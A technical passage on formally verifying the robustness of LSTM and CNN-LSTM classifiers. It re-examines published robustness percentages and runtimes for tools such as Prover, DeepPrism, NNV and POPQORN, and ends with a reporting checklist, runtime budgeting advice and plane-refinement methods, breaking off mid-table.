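Pal and Johnson measured PR for three audio classifiers. For the first dataset, they generated 1,000 half-second signals each of white, pink and brown noise, which differ in how their energy is spread across frequencies. They trained an LSTM on 800 signals of each type and selected 100 of each for verification. The network uses only the two spectral features described earlier and has an accuracy of 100%.

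The other dataset consists of Japanese vowel recordings, 270 for training and 370 for testing. Pal and Johnson trained an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM on it. The accuracies they report imply that the LSTM classified 346 test recordings correctly and the CNN-LSTM classified 357 correctly.

For each network, the study used five noise levels, from 50% to 90% of the mean, and all four perturbation patterns. Each pattern changed either feature 1 or every feature, at either one step or every step. The study doesn't state which step was changed in the single-step patterns. It also didn't include an attack, so it gives no upper limit on the share of robust inputs.

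The table shows PR when every step may change. The noise LSTM's results are the same for one feature and for both, so they share a column.

| Noise level | Noise LSTM, feature 1 or both | Vowel LSTM, feature 1 | Vowel LSTM, all features | Vowel CNN-LSTM, feature 1 | Vowel CNN-LSTM, all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80.33 | 68.21 | 74.86 | 49.13 | 65.89 |
| 60% | 71.67 | 60.40 | 50.29 | 40.75 | 43.64 |
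| 70% | 25.67 | 50.29 | 27.17 | 34.68 | 18.78 |
| 80% | 12.33 | 43.93 | 13.01 | 30.63 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 8.33 | 39.02 | 8.38 | 26.58 | 0 |

With all features and steps perturbed, PR falls below 10% for all three networks. The noise LSTM's sharpest drop is between 60% and 70% noise, from 215 proofs to 77. Since there are 100 signals of each type, a loss of 138 proofs must involve at least two types. Separate results for white, pink and brown noise would show whether the verifier fails on whole classes at once.

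Changing a single step has much less effect. The share of inputs proved robust stays at 100% for the vowel LSTM at every noise level and between 96.82% and 97.39% for the CNN-LSTM, but falls from 98% to 63.33% for the noise LSTM. The vowel results are hard to use for comparing networks because their flat curves show only that most proved radii exceed the largest perturbation tested.

The results for every step have the opposite problem. At the lowest noise level, 50%, the verifier already fails on between a fifth and a half of the inputs. The study has no results for noise of 5% or 10%, which may matter more in practice.

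The CNN-LSTM is more accurate than the vowel LSTM, but its PR is lower in every row of the table. The CNN-LSTM may actually be less robust, or its convolutional layers may enlarge the perturbation before it reaches the LSTM, which would loosen the verifier's bounds. Attacking both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Checking the published tables

If a study tests n inputs, every percentage it reports must be a whole number divided by n. Readers can use this to check the stated sample size.

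The caption of the noise results table gives 100 test sequences. Every PR would then be a whole number, but the table contains values such as 80.33% and 71.67%. All of its values fit 300 sequences. For example, 80.33% is 241 of 300. Pal and Johnson's text describes 100 sequences of each noise type, so the caption probably omits "of each type".

The values for the vowel LSTM fit a total of 346 test sequences, the number that the network classified correctly, although the caption refers to all test sequences, which would be 370. According to the text, too, the experiment used only correctly classified sequences.

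Each of the CNN-LSTM's results should therefore correspond to a whole number of its own 357 correct sequences, but only the zero does. They all match whole numbers out of 346, if Pal and Johnson truncated the decimals instead of rounding them.

| Printed PR | Closest fraction of 346 | Closest fraction of 357 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96.82 | 335/346 = 96.821% | 346/357 = 96.919% |
| 65.89 | 228/346 = 65.896% | 235/357 = 65.826% |
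| 49.13 | 170/346 = 49.133% | 175/357 = 49.020% |
| 3.17 | 11/346 = 3.179% | 11/357 = 3.081% |

Pal and Johnson may have tested the CNN-LSTM on the sequences that the other network classified correctly. The CNN-LSTM would misclassify some of these even without noise, and they would count as failures at every noise level. This fits the odd result that 11 sequences fail at both 50% and 90% noise when feature 1 changes at one step. Up to nine of the 11 could be such misclassifications, since nine is the smallest number of failures in the table.

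Alternatively, they may have tested the right 357 sequences but divided by the LSTM's count by mistake. The true PR at 50% noise on every value would then be 228/357, or 63.9%, instead of 65.9%. No percentage would change by more than about three points, so the overall pattern would be the same.

A more serious problem is that PR is higher for a larger perturbation set, as mentioned in the section on specifications. If the radii match, any sequence proved robust to perturbations of all twelve features should also count as proved robust to perturbations of feature 1 alone. The table below shows how many sequences are missing from the feature 1 count, assuming 346 sequences for both networks.

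| Network and noise level | Proved with feature 1 perturbed | Proved with all features perturbed | Smallest number that should have been added to the feature-1 count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, 50% | 236 | 259 | 23 |
| CNN-LSTM, 50% | 170 | 228 | 58 |
| CNN-LSTM, 60% | 141 | 151 | 10 |

The noise LSTM's results count against the earlier explanation that the two experiments used different means, and therefore different radii for feature 1. Its PR is the same at all five levels whether one feature changes or both. Since its PR falls from 72% to 26% between 60% and 70% noise, even a modest difference in the noise on feature 1 should have changed the results. The explanation works only if the two experiments calculated the mean differently.

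A verifier may also use worse bounds on a smaller set, but it would be surprising if that affected 58 of 346 sequences. The reachable sets may also have been calculated incorrectly, given the doubts about how the tool handles the LSTM's products. If the calculation is unsound, the PR values cannot be taken as lower limits on the true share of robust inputs.

One could check this by printing the limits on feature 1 for both patterns and rerunning the affected sequences. If the limits match and the results are still reversed, the problem is in the verifier, not the specification.

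The identical columns for the noise LSTM are also worth checking, because they would appear if the program had changed only feature 1 in both cases. Pal and Johnson suggest instead that feature 1 largely determines the class. This is plausible, especially if they didn't rescale the features, because a spectral centroid is usually hundreds or thousands of hertz and a spectral slope is a tiny number. *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) has a chapter on the same study and a separate section on over-approximating the LSTM layer, so anyone planning to use these figures should compare them with the tables there.

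### How much of the curve belongs to the verifier

Running several verifiers on the same network shows how much of the drop in the share of inputs proved robust comes from loose bounds. Lin and colleagues did this for FSDD, a dataset of spoken digits, and GSC, a dataset of single spoken words from 35 classes. Each verifier bounded each product with one pair of planes, without further refinement. The table gives the percentage of inputs each verifier proved robust.

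| Noise level | FSDD: RNN-Guard | FSDD: Prover | FSDD: DeepPrism | GSC: RNN-Guard | GSC: Prover | GSC: DeepPrism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −100 dB | 51 | 97 | 97 | 20 | 44 | 46 |
| −95 dB | 39 | 90 | 90 | 6 | 28 | 29 |
| −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| −85 dB | 11 | 81 | 84 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| −80 dB | 0 | 70 | 72 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On FSDD, the share of inputs that RNN-Guard proves robust falls from 51% to 0% as the perturbation grows. DeepPrism still proves 72% robust at −80 dB, so most of the inputs that RNN-Guard fails to prove at that level are robust, and they go unproved because of the verifier rather than a fragile network.

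The Prover figures of 86% and 70% match those Ryou and colleagues reported for Prover's basic version on 100 recordings, so Lin and colleagues may have used the same network and sample. If they did, DeepPrism proved robustness for two more recordings than Prover did at −80 dB.

GSC's much lower percentages don't necessarily mean that its network is less robust. GSC has 35 classes, so a proof has to rule out 34 wrong answers, compared with nine for FSDD, and it fails if the bound for any one of them is too loose. Without an attack, it is impossible to know whether the 97% of GSC inputs that DeepPrism leaves unproved at −80 dB are mostly vulnerable or mostly undecided.

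Lin and colleagues also tested the verifiers on an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Perturbation radius | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 51 | 77 | 84 |
| 0.07 | 39 | 48 | 59 |
| 0.09 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

RNN-Guard's first five results on the reviews are 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0, the same as on FSDD. The two experiments use different data, networks and units of noise, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Two of RNN-Guard's running times in the review experiment also match its times on GSC to the hundredth of a second. At least one of the tables probably contains copied values, and RNN-Guard's figures for FSDD and the reviews are unreliable until someone repeats the tests.

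The share of inputs proved robust depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ryou and colleagues changed only one part of Prover, the bounds for the squaring and logarithm steps that turn a recording into features. With linear bounds, Prover certified 86% of FSDD recordings at a perturbation of −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. With interval bounds, it certified 61% and 20%. At −80 dB, the interval version left 80 of the 100 recordings unproved, but at least 50 of those are robust, because the linear version proved them.

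Loose bounds can reverse the conclusion of a comparison between networks. Ryou and colleagues certified MNIST networks with one, two and three LSTM layers at a radius of 0.01, using 100 correctly classified images per network. They ran Prover first with a single plane on each side of every product, then with a refinement step that combines several planes.

| LSTM layers | Single planes | With refinement |
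| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 65% | 95% |

The large apparent loss of robustness in the middle column as layers are added is mostly an effect of the single-plane bounds. With refinement, the trend disappears or even reverses, though a difference of four points is within the sampling error.

The same caution applies when comparing networks of different widths. On MNIST at a radius of 0.012, Lin and colleagues found that doubling a one-layer LSTM from 32 to 64 units raised Prover's success rate from 45% to 81%, while DeepPrism's rose from 83% to 88%. A reader who saw only Prover's figures could overestimate how much the extra width improves robustness.

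When several sound verifiers have run on the same inputs, counting every input that at least one of them proved robust gives the best lower limit on the number of robust inputs. This count is at least as high as the best single verifier's, and often higher, because different bounding planes suit different inputs. Readers can rarely calculate it from published tables, because these give totals instead of results for each input.

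### A reporting checklist

A report on PR should include the following:

- **Perturbation set.** Give the norm, the unit, which features and steps may change, and whether the noise applies to the raw signal or to features. If the radius is a percentage, also give the actual number for each feature.
- **Inputs.** State how many there are, how they were chosen, and whether they include any that the network misclassifies. Use the same inputs for every network and verifier where possible.
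- **Counts.** List how many inputs the verifier proved, how many have a confirmed counterexample, and how many remain undecided, with time-outs listed separately. "60 proved, 25 refuted, 15 undecided" is much more informative than "PR = 60%".
- **Accuracy.** Report the network's ordinary accuracy on the full test set, so that readers can calculate certified accuracy.
- **Verifier.** Name the version, the relaxation, any refinement and the time limit, and state whether the tool compares separate score ranges or bounds the differences between scores.
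- **Attack.** Name the method and its number of steps and restarts, and run it on the same perturbation sets as the verifier.
- **Range of radii.** Start where nearly every proof succeeds and continue until few do. Publish the largest proved radius for each input as a data file.
- **Classes.** Give PR for each class, since an average of 67% could mean that two classes are fully proved and a third not at all.
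- **Uncertainty.** Give a confidence interval for each percentage. When comparing two verifiers, report how many inputs only one of them proved.
- **Consistency.** Before publishing, check that every percentage matches a whole number of inputs, that no input has both a proof and a counterexample, and that PR doesn't rise when the perturbation set grows.

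## Estimating and comparing runtime

Measuring PR for 300 recordings at five radii can take 1,500 proofs, so estimating the time for one proof beforehand is useful. The estimate below applies to verifiers such as Prover and DeepPrism, which enclose every gate product between two planes and then use back-substitution.

### Counting the work

An LSTM unit has three gate products at each step, so a layer with h units and T steps has about 3hT of them. With 4 steps and 32 units, that makes 384 surfaces to enclose. Prover solves one linear program for each upper plane and another for each lower plane, or 768 in total. DeepPrism solves for both planes at once, which takes 384. (If the memory starts at zero, the forget gate has nothing to scale at the first step, and 32 of the surfaces drop out.)

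The verifier also needs the range of the inputs to every product. At each step, it computes lower and upper bounds on four pre-activations and one cell state for each of the h hidden units, or 10h bounds in total. It substitutes each bound back to the start of the sequence, so a sequence of T steps takes T(T + 1)/2 rounds of substitution. Each round multiplies a 10h × 4h matrix of coefficients by the gates' 4h × (h + n) weight matrix, where n is the number of inputs, which takes about 40h²(h + n) multiplications.

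| Quantity | Formula | 4 steps, 32 units, 196 inputs per step | 100 steps, 128 units, 12 inputs per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products to enclose | 3hT | 384 | 38,400 |
| Linear programs, planes solved separately | 6hT | 768 | 76,800 |
| Linear programs, planes solved jointly | 3hT | 384 | 38,400 |
| Rounds of back-substitution | T(T + 1)/2 | 10 | 5,050 |
| Multiplications in all rounds | 20h²(h + n)·T(T + 1) | 93 million | 463 billion |

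The number of linear programs grows in proportion to T, while the work for back-substitution grows with T². For the larger network in the table, computing Prover's planes would take about two and a half minutes at the speed worked out below. A modern graphics card can do the 463 billion multiplications for back-substitution in about a second. The linear programs should therefore take up most of the runtime except on very long sequences.

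Back-substitution affects runtime more in tools that find their planes by formula. For example, Xie and Alanwar's CROWN bounds on long film reviews took minutes each to compute.

DeepPrism solves half as many linear programs as Prover, but each one is larger, so the work doesn't halve. If both use the same number of sample points, DeepPrism's joint program has twice as many plane coefficients and twice as many constraints as one of Prover's. Its objective also contains eight absolute values, each of which usually adds a variable and two constraints.

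The count can be much lower when the perturbation starts late in the sequence, because every step before the first perturbed one has a single known value and needs no planes. With 32 units and 30 steps, perturbing every step gives 2,880 products, while perturbing only the last step gives 96.

Convolutional layers before the LSTM don't increase the number of linear programs in this estimate, but they make every back-substitution longer. A convolutional front end as large as VGG16 can need far more time and memory than the LSTM.

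The estimate doesn't apply to star sets, which use linear programs for a different purpose. A star verifier that finds every range exactly solves about 10hT programs, each involving all the weights added so far. With 32 units and 14 frames of 56 pixels, that makes 4,480 programs. The last ones have around 2,000 variables, while Prover's programs have three. A count of linear programs is therefore useful only for comparing verifiers whose programs are similar in size.

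### Memory and parallel hardware

Linear bounds need little memory. The two planes that bound each product have six coefficients in total, so the bounds for all 38,400 products in the larger example take less than 2 MB at eight bytes per number. The coefficients used during back-substitution take several more megabytes.

A star can need much more memory. With four constraints per product, the constraint matrix in the 14-frame example has 5,376 rows and 2,128 columns, which takes about 92 MB if the program stores every entry. A sequence ten times as long needs a hundred times as much, about 9 GB. Storing only the nonzero entries reduces the 9 GB to less than 100 MB, and memory then grows in proportion to the sequence length.

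A graphics processor (GPU) is well suited to back-substitution, which consists of matrix multiplications. It can process all the units in a time step in parallel, and many recordings in parallel, but it still has to process the time steps of each recording in order.

The work within each step is also sequential. The verifier first encloses the products of the forget and input gates, then finds the range of the new cell state, and only then encloses the output gate's product. Four steps therefore take eight stages, however many processors are available. The products within a stage are independent of each other. With 32 units, each step has 64 products in its first stage and 32 in its second.

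The small linear programs benefit less from a GPU. Lin and colleagues used a computer with an NVIDIA GeForce 4090, but they solved the programs with Gurobi 11.0, which runs on the CPU. If those programs take up most of the runtime, a faster GPU would barely reduce it, but spreading them over more CPU cores should help.

Another option is to replace the solver with a rougher method that handles thousands of products at once on the GPU. The proofs would remain sound, because the offset step makes any plane valid. But with worse planes, the verifier would prove fewer inputs robust.

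### Testing the estimate on DeepPrism's timings

Lin and colleagues' results include six LSTMs of different sizes, all trained on MNIST and tested at a radius of 0.012. For each verifier, the table gives the percentage of images it proved robust, followed by its time.

| Frames | Units | Layers | Products | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 384 | 40%, 5.84 | 45%, 1.47 | 83%, 1.79 |
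| 4 | 32 | 2 | 768 | 25%, 11.83 | 49%, 3.02 | 68%, 3.57 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 1,152 | 20%, 17.71 | 25%, 4.56 | 59%, 5.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 768 | 53%, 11.60 | 81%, 2.84 | 88%, 3.15 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 1,536 | 62%, 22.84 | 86%, 5.46 | 93%, 6.18 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 672 | 7%, 10.89 | 14%, 2.70 | 53%, 3.03 |

The paper doesn't specify the unit for the times or whether they are per image. They are most likely in seconds per image. An appendix to the preprint, *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation* (2025), describes a test on 100 randomly selected images in which any image that takes more than 120 seconds counts as a failure. All the average times for MNIST are below that limit.

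The number of linear programs also supports reading the figure as 1.47 seconds per image. At that speed, Prover spent at most 1.9 milliseconds on average on each of its 768 programs, which is reasonable for a general-purpose solver. If it took 1.47 minutes per image, the average would be more than a tenth of a second, which is very slow for a program with three variables. If 1.47 seconds covered all 100 images, the average would be about 0.02 milliseconds, which would require a lot of parallel processing. Reading the timing code would settle the question.

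If the runtimes are per image, Prover took 3.6 to 4.0 milliseconds per product for all six networks, and DeepPrism took 4.0 to 4.7. The number of products therefore predicts runtime well, even though the networks differ in width, depth and sequence length.

Width gives the clearest evidence that back-substitution isn't the bottleneck. Going from 32 to 128 units multiplies the number of products by 4 and the multiplications in back-substitution by about 23, but Prover's time rose by a factor of 3.7. Sequence length is a weaker test because splitting the same image into seven frames instead of four makes each frame smaller, so the matrices shrink as the number of rounds grows.

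Proportional growth shows that most of the time goes into handling individual products, but it doesn't prove that solving the linear programs is slow. RNN-Guard, which uses zonotopes, also took a nearly constant time per product, about 15 to 16 milliseconds. A profiler could show how much time the solver takes and how much goes into sampling points, setting up each linear program and shifting the planes.

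On MNIST, a joint program was slower than two separate ones for all six networks, by 11% to 22%, although Lin and colleagues had expected it to be faster. DeepPrism was faster than Prover on the speech datasets, by about 4% on FSDD and 15% to 17% on GSC. These differences are small compared with the effect of the planes on how many inputs each verifier proves robust.

Dividing the average runtime per image by the fraction of images proved robust gives the time per successful proof. For the smallest network, this was 1.47/0.45, or 3.3 seconds, for Prover and 2.2 seconds for DeepPrism. With seven frames, it was 19 seconds for Prover and 5.7 seconds for DeepPrism. With 64 or 128 units, the two verifiers' times were within 5% of each other.

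When a verifier uses one pair of planes per product, increasing the radius hardly affects its runtime, because the number of products to enclose stays the same. On FSDD, Prover's time stayed between 21.74 and 21.96 as the radius increased from −100 to −80 dB, while the percentage it proved fell from 97% to 70%. With refinement, runtime increases with the radius, because more proofs fail and each failed proof uses every step of the search.

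#### Averages that may not match

RNN-Guard's times may be averages over a different set of inputs than Prover's. In the speech and film-review results, RNN-Guard has no time listed wherever it proved nothing. Prover has a time of 26.32 at a radius where it also proved nothing. One explanation is that RNN-Guard's average covers only successful proofs, while Prover's covers every attempt. If so, the two columns are not directly comparable.

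Counting products also shows an error in the times for finer divisions, where DeepPrism splits each product's rectangle into parts and bounds each part separately. The two-layer network with 32 units has 768 products, the same as the one-layer network with 64 units. With 16 parts, the one-layer network took about 48 to 50 seconds, but the time listed for the two-layer network is about 38 seconds.

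The six times listed for that two-layer network at different radii exactly match those of the 128-unit network with 4 parts. Its times with 9 parts likewise match those of the three-layer network with 4 parts. These twelve values are almost certainly copying errors, so they are unreliable for estimating the runtime of a finer division.

### The audio study's runtimes

Pal and Johnson report a total verification time for each combination of network, noise level and perturbation pattern. They ran the experiments on a Windows 10 computer with an Intel i7-8850H processor and 16 GB of memory. The table shows these totals divided by the number of sequences consistent with the percentages they report.

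| Network | Sequences | Range of totals | Typical time per sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise LSTM | 300 | 0.25 to 0.31 s | 0.9 ms |
| Vowel LSTM | 346 | 0.99 to 1.15 s | 3 ms |
| Vowel CNN-LSTM | 346 | 3.91 to 5.50 s | 12 ms |

The CNN-LSTM took about four times as long as the plain LSTM on the same kind of data. That ratio may not apply to other networks. Pal and Johnson don't give the number of filters or LSTM units, so the extra time could come from the convolutions, a larger LSTM, or more features entering the LSTM at each step. Timing the convolutional layers separately would show which.

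In their tables, the total runtime was lower at 90% noise than at 50% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and pattern. The only increase was from 0.3018 to 0.3093 seconds. These results don't match their statement that runtimes tend to rise with the noise level.

A method that pushes a single set through the network should take about the same time as the noise grows. An exact star method would split its stars more often and would usually take longer. The flat runtimes are therefore further evidence that the analysis wasn't exact, despite its name in the paper.

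#### Are a few milliseconds plausible?

If the vowel LSTM has 32 units and a typical recording has 15 steps, it has 1,440 products, and NNV's 3 milliseconds leave 2 microseconds for each. Prover needed almost 2,000 times as long per product on a newer processor, so NNV can't have solved a linear program for each one.

A simple interval calculation could finish in a few milliseconds, since it needs only some small matrix multiplications at each step. A star calculation that solves linear programs seems unlikely to be that fast. When Tran and colleagues used stars on a ReLU network with only four memory units, the version that solved a linear program for every range took 0.13 seconds for 20 steps, more than 40 times the vowel LSTM's average.

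The totals could be mislabeled averages per sequence. One second per sequence for the vowel LSTM and four for the CNN-LSTM would be much more believable for a star method. But the slow first runs make this explanation less likely.

The CNN-LSTM took 5.50 seconds with 50% noise on one feature at one step, compared with about 4.57 seconds for the same pattern at the other noise levels. If the 5.50 seconds is a total, loading and compiling code at the start of the experiment could easily account for the extra 0.93 seconds. If it is an average over 346 sequences, the start-up would have had to take more than five minutes to account for the difference.

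Start-up doesn't explain why perturbing one step of the noise LSTM's input took about 18% longer than perturbing all of them, at all noise levels. It should take no longer, because any steps before the perturbed one are fixed. Pal and Johnson call some of the runtime patterns "peculiar" and suggest repeating the evaluation.

Anyone who wants to budget from these figures should find the timer in the public code and check:

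- whether it starts before the program builds the input star,
- whether it includes the LSTM layer and the calculation of the final score ranges,
- whether the program adds up the times or averages them, and
- whether any sequences run in parallel.

A simpler check is to time one experiment with a stopwatch. If verifying 346 sequences takes ten minutes but the program reports one second, its timer covers only a small part of the work.

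The runtimes also matter for whether to trust the percentages. If the timer covers the whole calculation, the LSTM layer bounds the gate products very quickly. Interval bounds would be fast and sound, but an unsound shortcut could also be this fast. The sampling test described in the section on star sets can reveal such a shortcut.

### Published timings for POPQORN

Ko and colleagues ran POPQORN on a server with 16 NVIDIA Tesla K80 GPUs. Certifying 1,000 samples took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and one day for LSTMs with 14. That is about 14 and 86 seconds per sample with all 16 GPUs working, or 230 and 1,380 seconds of GPU time.

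Each of those times covers a binary search for the largest radius POPQORN could certify, and every radius tried requires new bounds for the whole network. A single proof is therefore several times faster, but Ko and colleagues don't say how many radii a typical search tried.

Going from 4 to 14 frames multiplied the runtime by about 6. The number of products grows by a factor of 3.5 and the number of back-substitution rounds by a factor of 10.5, so the measured growth lies between the two. The published times are too rough to support further conclusions, especially since some of the 4-frame networks had more units than the 14-frame ones.

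### Why times from different papers don't compare

Hardware is the most obvious difference between the results in this section, which come from a server with 16 older GPUs, a workstation with one recent GPU and a computer with 16 GB of memory. No single factor converts runtimes between these machines, because a newer GPU speeds up POPQORN's gradient descent but does little for Prover's linear programs.

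Two solvers can take very different times on the same small problem, and building the problem in Python or MATLAB can take longer than solving it. A program that reuses one model and changes only its numbers may run much faster than one that builds a new model for each product, even though the mathematics is identical.

A time limit affects both the average time and the percentage of inputs proved. With 128 units and each rectangle split into 16 parts, DeepPrism proved 99% of images at a radius of 0.008, in an average of 97.5 seconds per image (assuming the times are in seconds). If a slower computer took 25% longer, the average would be 122 seconds. Many of those proofs would exceed the 120-second limit and count as failures, even with the same network and method.

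The choice of inputs also affects runtime. The vowel recordings have between 7 and 29 steps, so long recordings could take several times as long to verify as short ones. With refinement, inputs that are easy to verify finish early, so the average runtime depends on how many of them the sample contains.

Papers may also report "verification time" for different tasks, such as one proof at a fixed radius, a search for the largest radius or a whole PR curve. A fair comparison requires running both tools on the same computer, with the same network, inputs, radius and time limit. If that isn't possible, the time per product is more informative than the time per input because it at least accounts for the size of the network.

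### Running a pilot

A small pilot on the computer that will run the full experiment gives a much better forecast than a published time.

1. Fix the perturbation set, the verifier's settings and the time limit. Pick about 20 inputs at random and add the longest sequence in the dataset.
2. Run one input and discard its time, so that loading and compiling code doesn't distort the average.
3. Run the remaining inputs at the smallest and largest radii. Record the verdict, the number of steps, the elapsed time and the highest memory use. If possible, time the convolutional layers, the planes and back-substitution separately.
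4. Cut a few sequences to several different lengths and fit the formula a + bT + cT² to the times. Here a covers fixed costs, b the work per step and c the growth of back-substitution.
5. Test the formula on a longer sequence that wasn't part of the fit.
6. Multiply the forecast by the number of inputs and radii, and divide by the number of proofs that can run in parallel.

Suppose a verifier takes 2.15 seconds for 5 steps, 4.5 seconds for 10 and 10.4 seconds for 20. The formula that fits these times is

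0.2 + 0.35T + 0.008T².

It predicts 27 seconds for 40 steps, which can be checked with a single run. For 100 steps it predicts 115 seconds, whereas multiplying the 20-step time by five would give only 52 seconds.

At 115 seconds per proof, checking 300 inputs at five radii each takes 48 hours. A binary search over the radii, described in the section on PR, needs at most three proofs per input instead of five, which reduces the total to at most 29 hours.

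Running eight proofs at once would bring the total below four hours, provided each has its own processor core and enough memory. If one proof needs 9 GB, a computer with 64 GB can run only six or seven at once. Running proofs in parallel would also save little time if the solver already uses every core for a single proof.

The pilot's mean time per input gives a better estimate of total runtime than the median. If 90% of inputs take 10 seconds and the other 10% reach a limit of 120 seconds, the median is 10 seconds but the mean is 21. More than half of the total time then goes to inputs that the verifier never settles. A shorter limit could save much of that time, but it is worthwhile only if few proofs succeed late, which can be checked in the pilot's records.

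If runtimes have a standard deviation of half the mean, a mean runtime estimated from 20 inputs has a 95% margin of error of about 22%. Time-outs increase the spread, so the time budget needs a generous reserve.

It helps to process the inputs in random order and save each result as soon as it is ready. If the experiment runs out of time, the finished inputs still form a random sample, as long as the proofs already under way are allowed to finish. Running the shortest sequences first would leave a sample with too many easy cases.

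## What to do with inputs that remain unproved

Some of the inputs that a first pass leaves unproved are vulnerable, and others are robust but the verifier's bounds are too loose to show it. It makes sense to attack all of them first, because a counterexample proves that an input is vulnerable, so there is no need to tighten its bounds. The next step is to tighten the bounds for inputs where the attack finds no counterexample, and to consider retraining only if too many are still undecided.

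### Attacking first

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the perturbation set and calculates how each input value affects a rival class's score minus the true class's score. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases this difference, resets any value outside its allowed range to the nearest limit, and repeats. A thorough attack tries several starting points and every rival class. On an LSTM, the gradient goes back through all the time steps, but each iteration of the attack still takes only one forward and one backward pass.

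A failed proof gives an extra starting point for the search for a counterexample. If the verifier uses back-substitution, its final bound on the margin is a linear function of the input, so the bound's lowest point is easy to find. For the two-unit cell in the section on gates, the bound was −0.036x − 0.057, which is lowest at x = 1.2. Running the cell at that input gives a margin of 0.102, so it is not a counterexample. The proof seems more likely to have failed because the bound is loose than because the network is vulnerable.

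Attacks also expose false proofs. Shi and colleagues ran PGD on the networks they used to compare verifiers. For one sigmoid network, an earlier study had reported 96 proofs out of 100 images, but only 92 of the images survived PGD. If both studies used the same images and radius, at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

### Mixing several planes per gate

Many different planes can validly bound the same gate product, and Prover's refinement generates several of them. It cuts the product's rectangle into two triangles along one diagonal, and into two more along the other. For each triangle, it solves its linear program again using sample points from that triangle only, then shifts the resulting plane until it is valid over the whole rectangle. Together with the original plane, this gives five candidates for the lower bound and five for the upper.

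Each of the five lower planes is at or below the surface at every point, so any weighted average of them is too, provided the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Prover can therefore use any such weights without risking a false proof. It calculates the lower bound on the margin by back-substitution, finds how that bound changes with each averaging weight across the network, and adjusts these weights to raise it. It stops when the bound is positive or after 100 rounds, and repeats the search for each rival class.

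In the two-unit cell, the five candidates for h₂ include only two different planes:

h₂ ≥ 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01 and
h₂ ≥ 0.13·o₂ + 0.63·c₂ − 0.17.

The original plane is close to the surface when o₂ and c₂ are small, and the other is close when they are large. Ryou and colleagues obtain weights that add up to 0.31 for the original plane and 0.69 for the other, which gives

h₂ ≥ 0.10·o₂ + 0.58·c₂ − 0.11.

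At x = 1.2, where the proof had failed, this plane is 0.04 below the true value instead of 0.11. But at x = −1.2 it is 0.07 below, whereas the original plane was almost exact. The table shows how this affects the bound on h₂ − h₁, which must be positive.

| Planes used | Bound at x = −1.2 | Bound at x = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original planes | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| New plane for h₂ only | −0.08 | −0.05 |
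| New planes for every product | At least 0.01 | At least 0.01 |
| True margin | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Replacing only the plane for h₂ moves the weakest point from one end of the range to the other. The proof succeeds only after Prover also adjusts the planes for the other products, which raises the guaranteed margin from −0.10 to 0.01.

On an MNIST network with four frames and two LSTM layers, refinement raised the share of images proved robust at a radius of 0.013 from 39% to 89%. But refinement takes longer. In a search for the largest radius it could certify on the first of seven frames, Prover averaged 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with refinement. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds for the same task.

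Refinement helped much less with longer sequences. For a one-layer network with seven frames and a radius of 0.01, it raised the share of inputs proved robust from 56% to 63%. Part of the reason may be that a mixture of planes is still a single plane. When both inputs to σ(x)·tanh(y) range from −1 to 1, the upper and lower planes must be at least 0.35 apart at the centre, whatever the mixing weights.

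#### How finely to divide the rectangle

DeepPrism uses the same idea with other divisions. Lin and colleagues tried eight of them on an MNIST network with four frames and two layers of 32 units. The table shows the percentage of images proved robust and the time, probably in seconds per image, for seven of these divisions.

| Division | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.014 | ε = 0.020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
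| 2 triangles | 97%, 7.79 | 68%, 12.13 | 18%, 14.47 |
| 4 triangles | 97%, 14.58 | 72%, 16.87 | 20%, 22.07 |
| 2 rectangles, vertical | 97%, 10.81 | 54%, 19.62 | 7%, 17.06 |
| 2 rectangles, horizontal | 97%, 8.42 | 86%, 17.26 | 28%, 19.53 |
| 4 rectangles | 97%, 18.69 | 93%, 19.74 | 54%, 21.72 |
| 9 rectangles | 97%, 28.18 | 95%, 33.09 | 57%, 31.68 |
| 16 rectangles | 97%, 38.02 | 96%, 38.69 | 64%, 38.39 |

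At the smallest radius, the finer divisions take up to five times as long and prove nothing more. At 0.020, going from 4 rectangles to 16 raises the share proved from 54% to 64%, while the listed time rises from 21.72 to 38.39 seconds. The true increase in time is probably larger, because the times for 9 and 16 rectangles appear to come from other networks (see the section on runtime). A network of this size should need about 48 to 50 seconds with 16 rectangles, so each extra proof would take about 270 seconds of additional computing, compared with 170 according to the printed times.

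It is therefore better to start with a coarse division and use a finer one only for the images that fail. At a radius of 0.014, using 4 rectangles on every image and then 16 on the 7% that remain unproved would take about 23 seconds on average, or somewhat more because the hardest images take longest. Using 16 rectangles on every image would take about twice as long.

The direction of the cut matters as well as the number of parts. With two rectangles at a radius of 0.014, the horizontal cut proved 86% of the inputs and the vertical cut 54%. If the horizontal cut divides the range of y, a likely reason is that tanh(y) bends more sharply than σ(x), so fitting each part of its range separately helps more.

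These divisions only decide where each plane fits the surface closely. Every plane must still be valid over the whole rectangle, because the verifier averages the planes and uses the result throughout the rectangle. Anyone who reimplements the method should check that the offset step covers the full rectangle, not just the part that was sampled.

### Splitting a range into cases

Branch and bound splits a range into cases and proves each one separately, using bounds that need to hold only for that case.

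It can settle the "unknown" case from the opening example, where the hidden state of a one-unit LSTM had to stay above 0.08. The interval bounds that failed on the full range of x succeed on smaller ranges:

| Range of x | Lower bound on the hidden state | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.071 | Not proved, so split |
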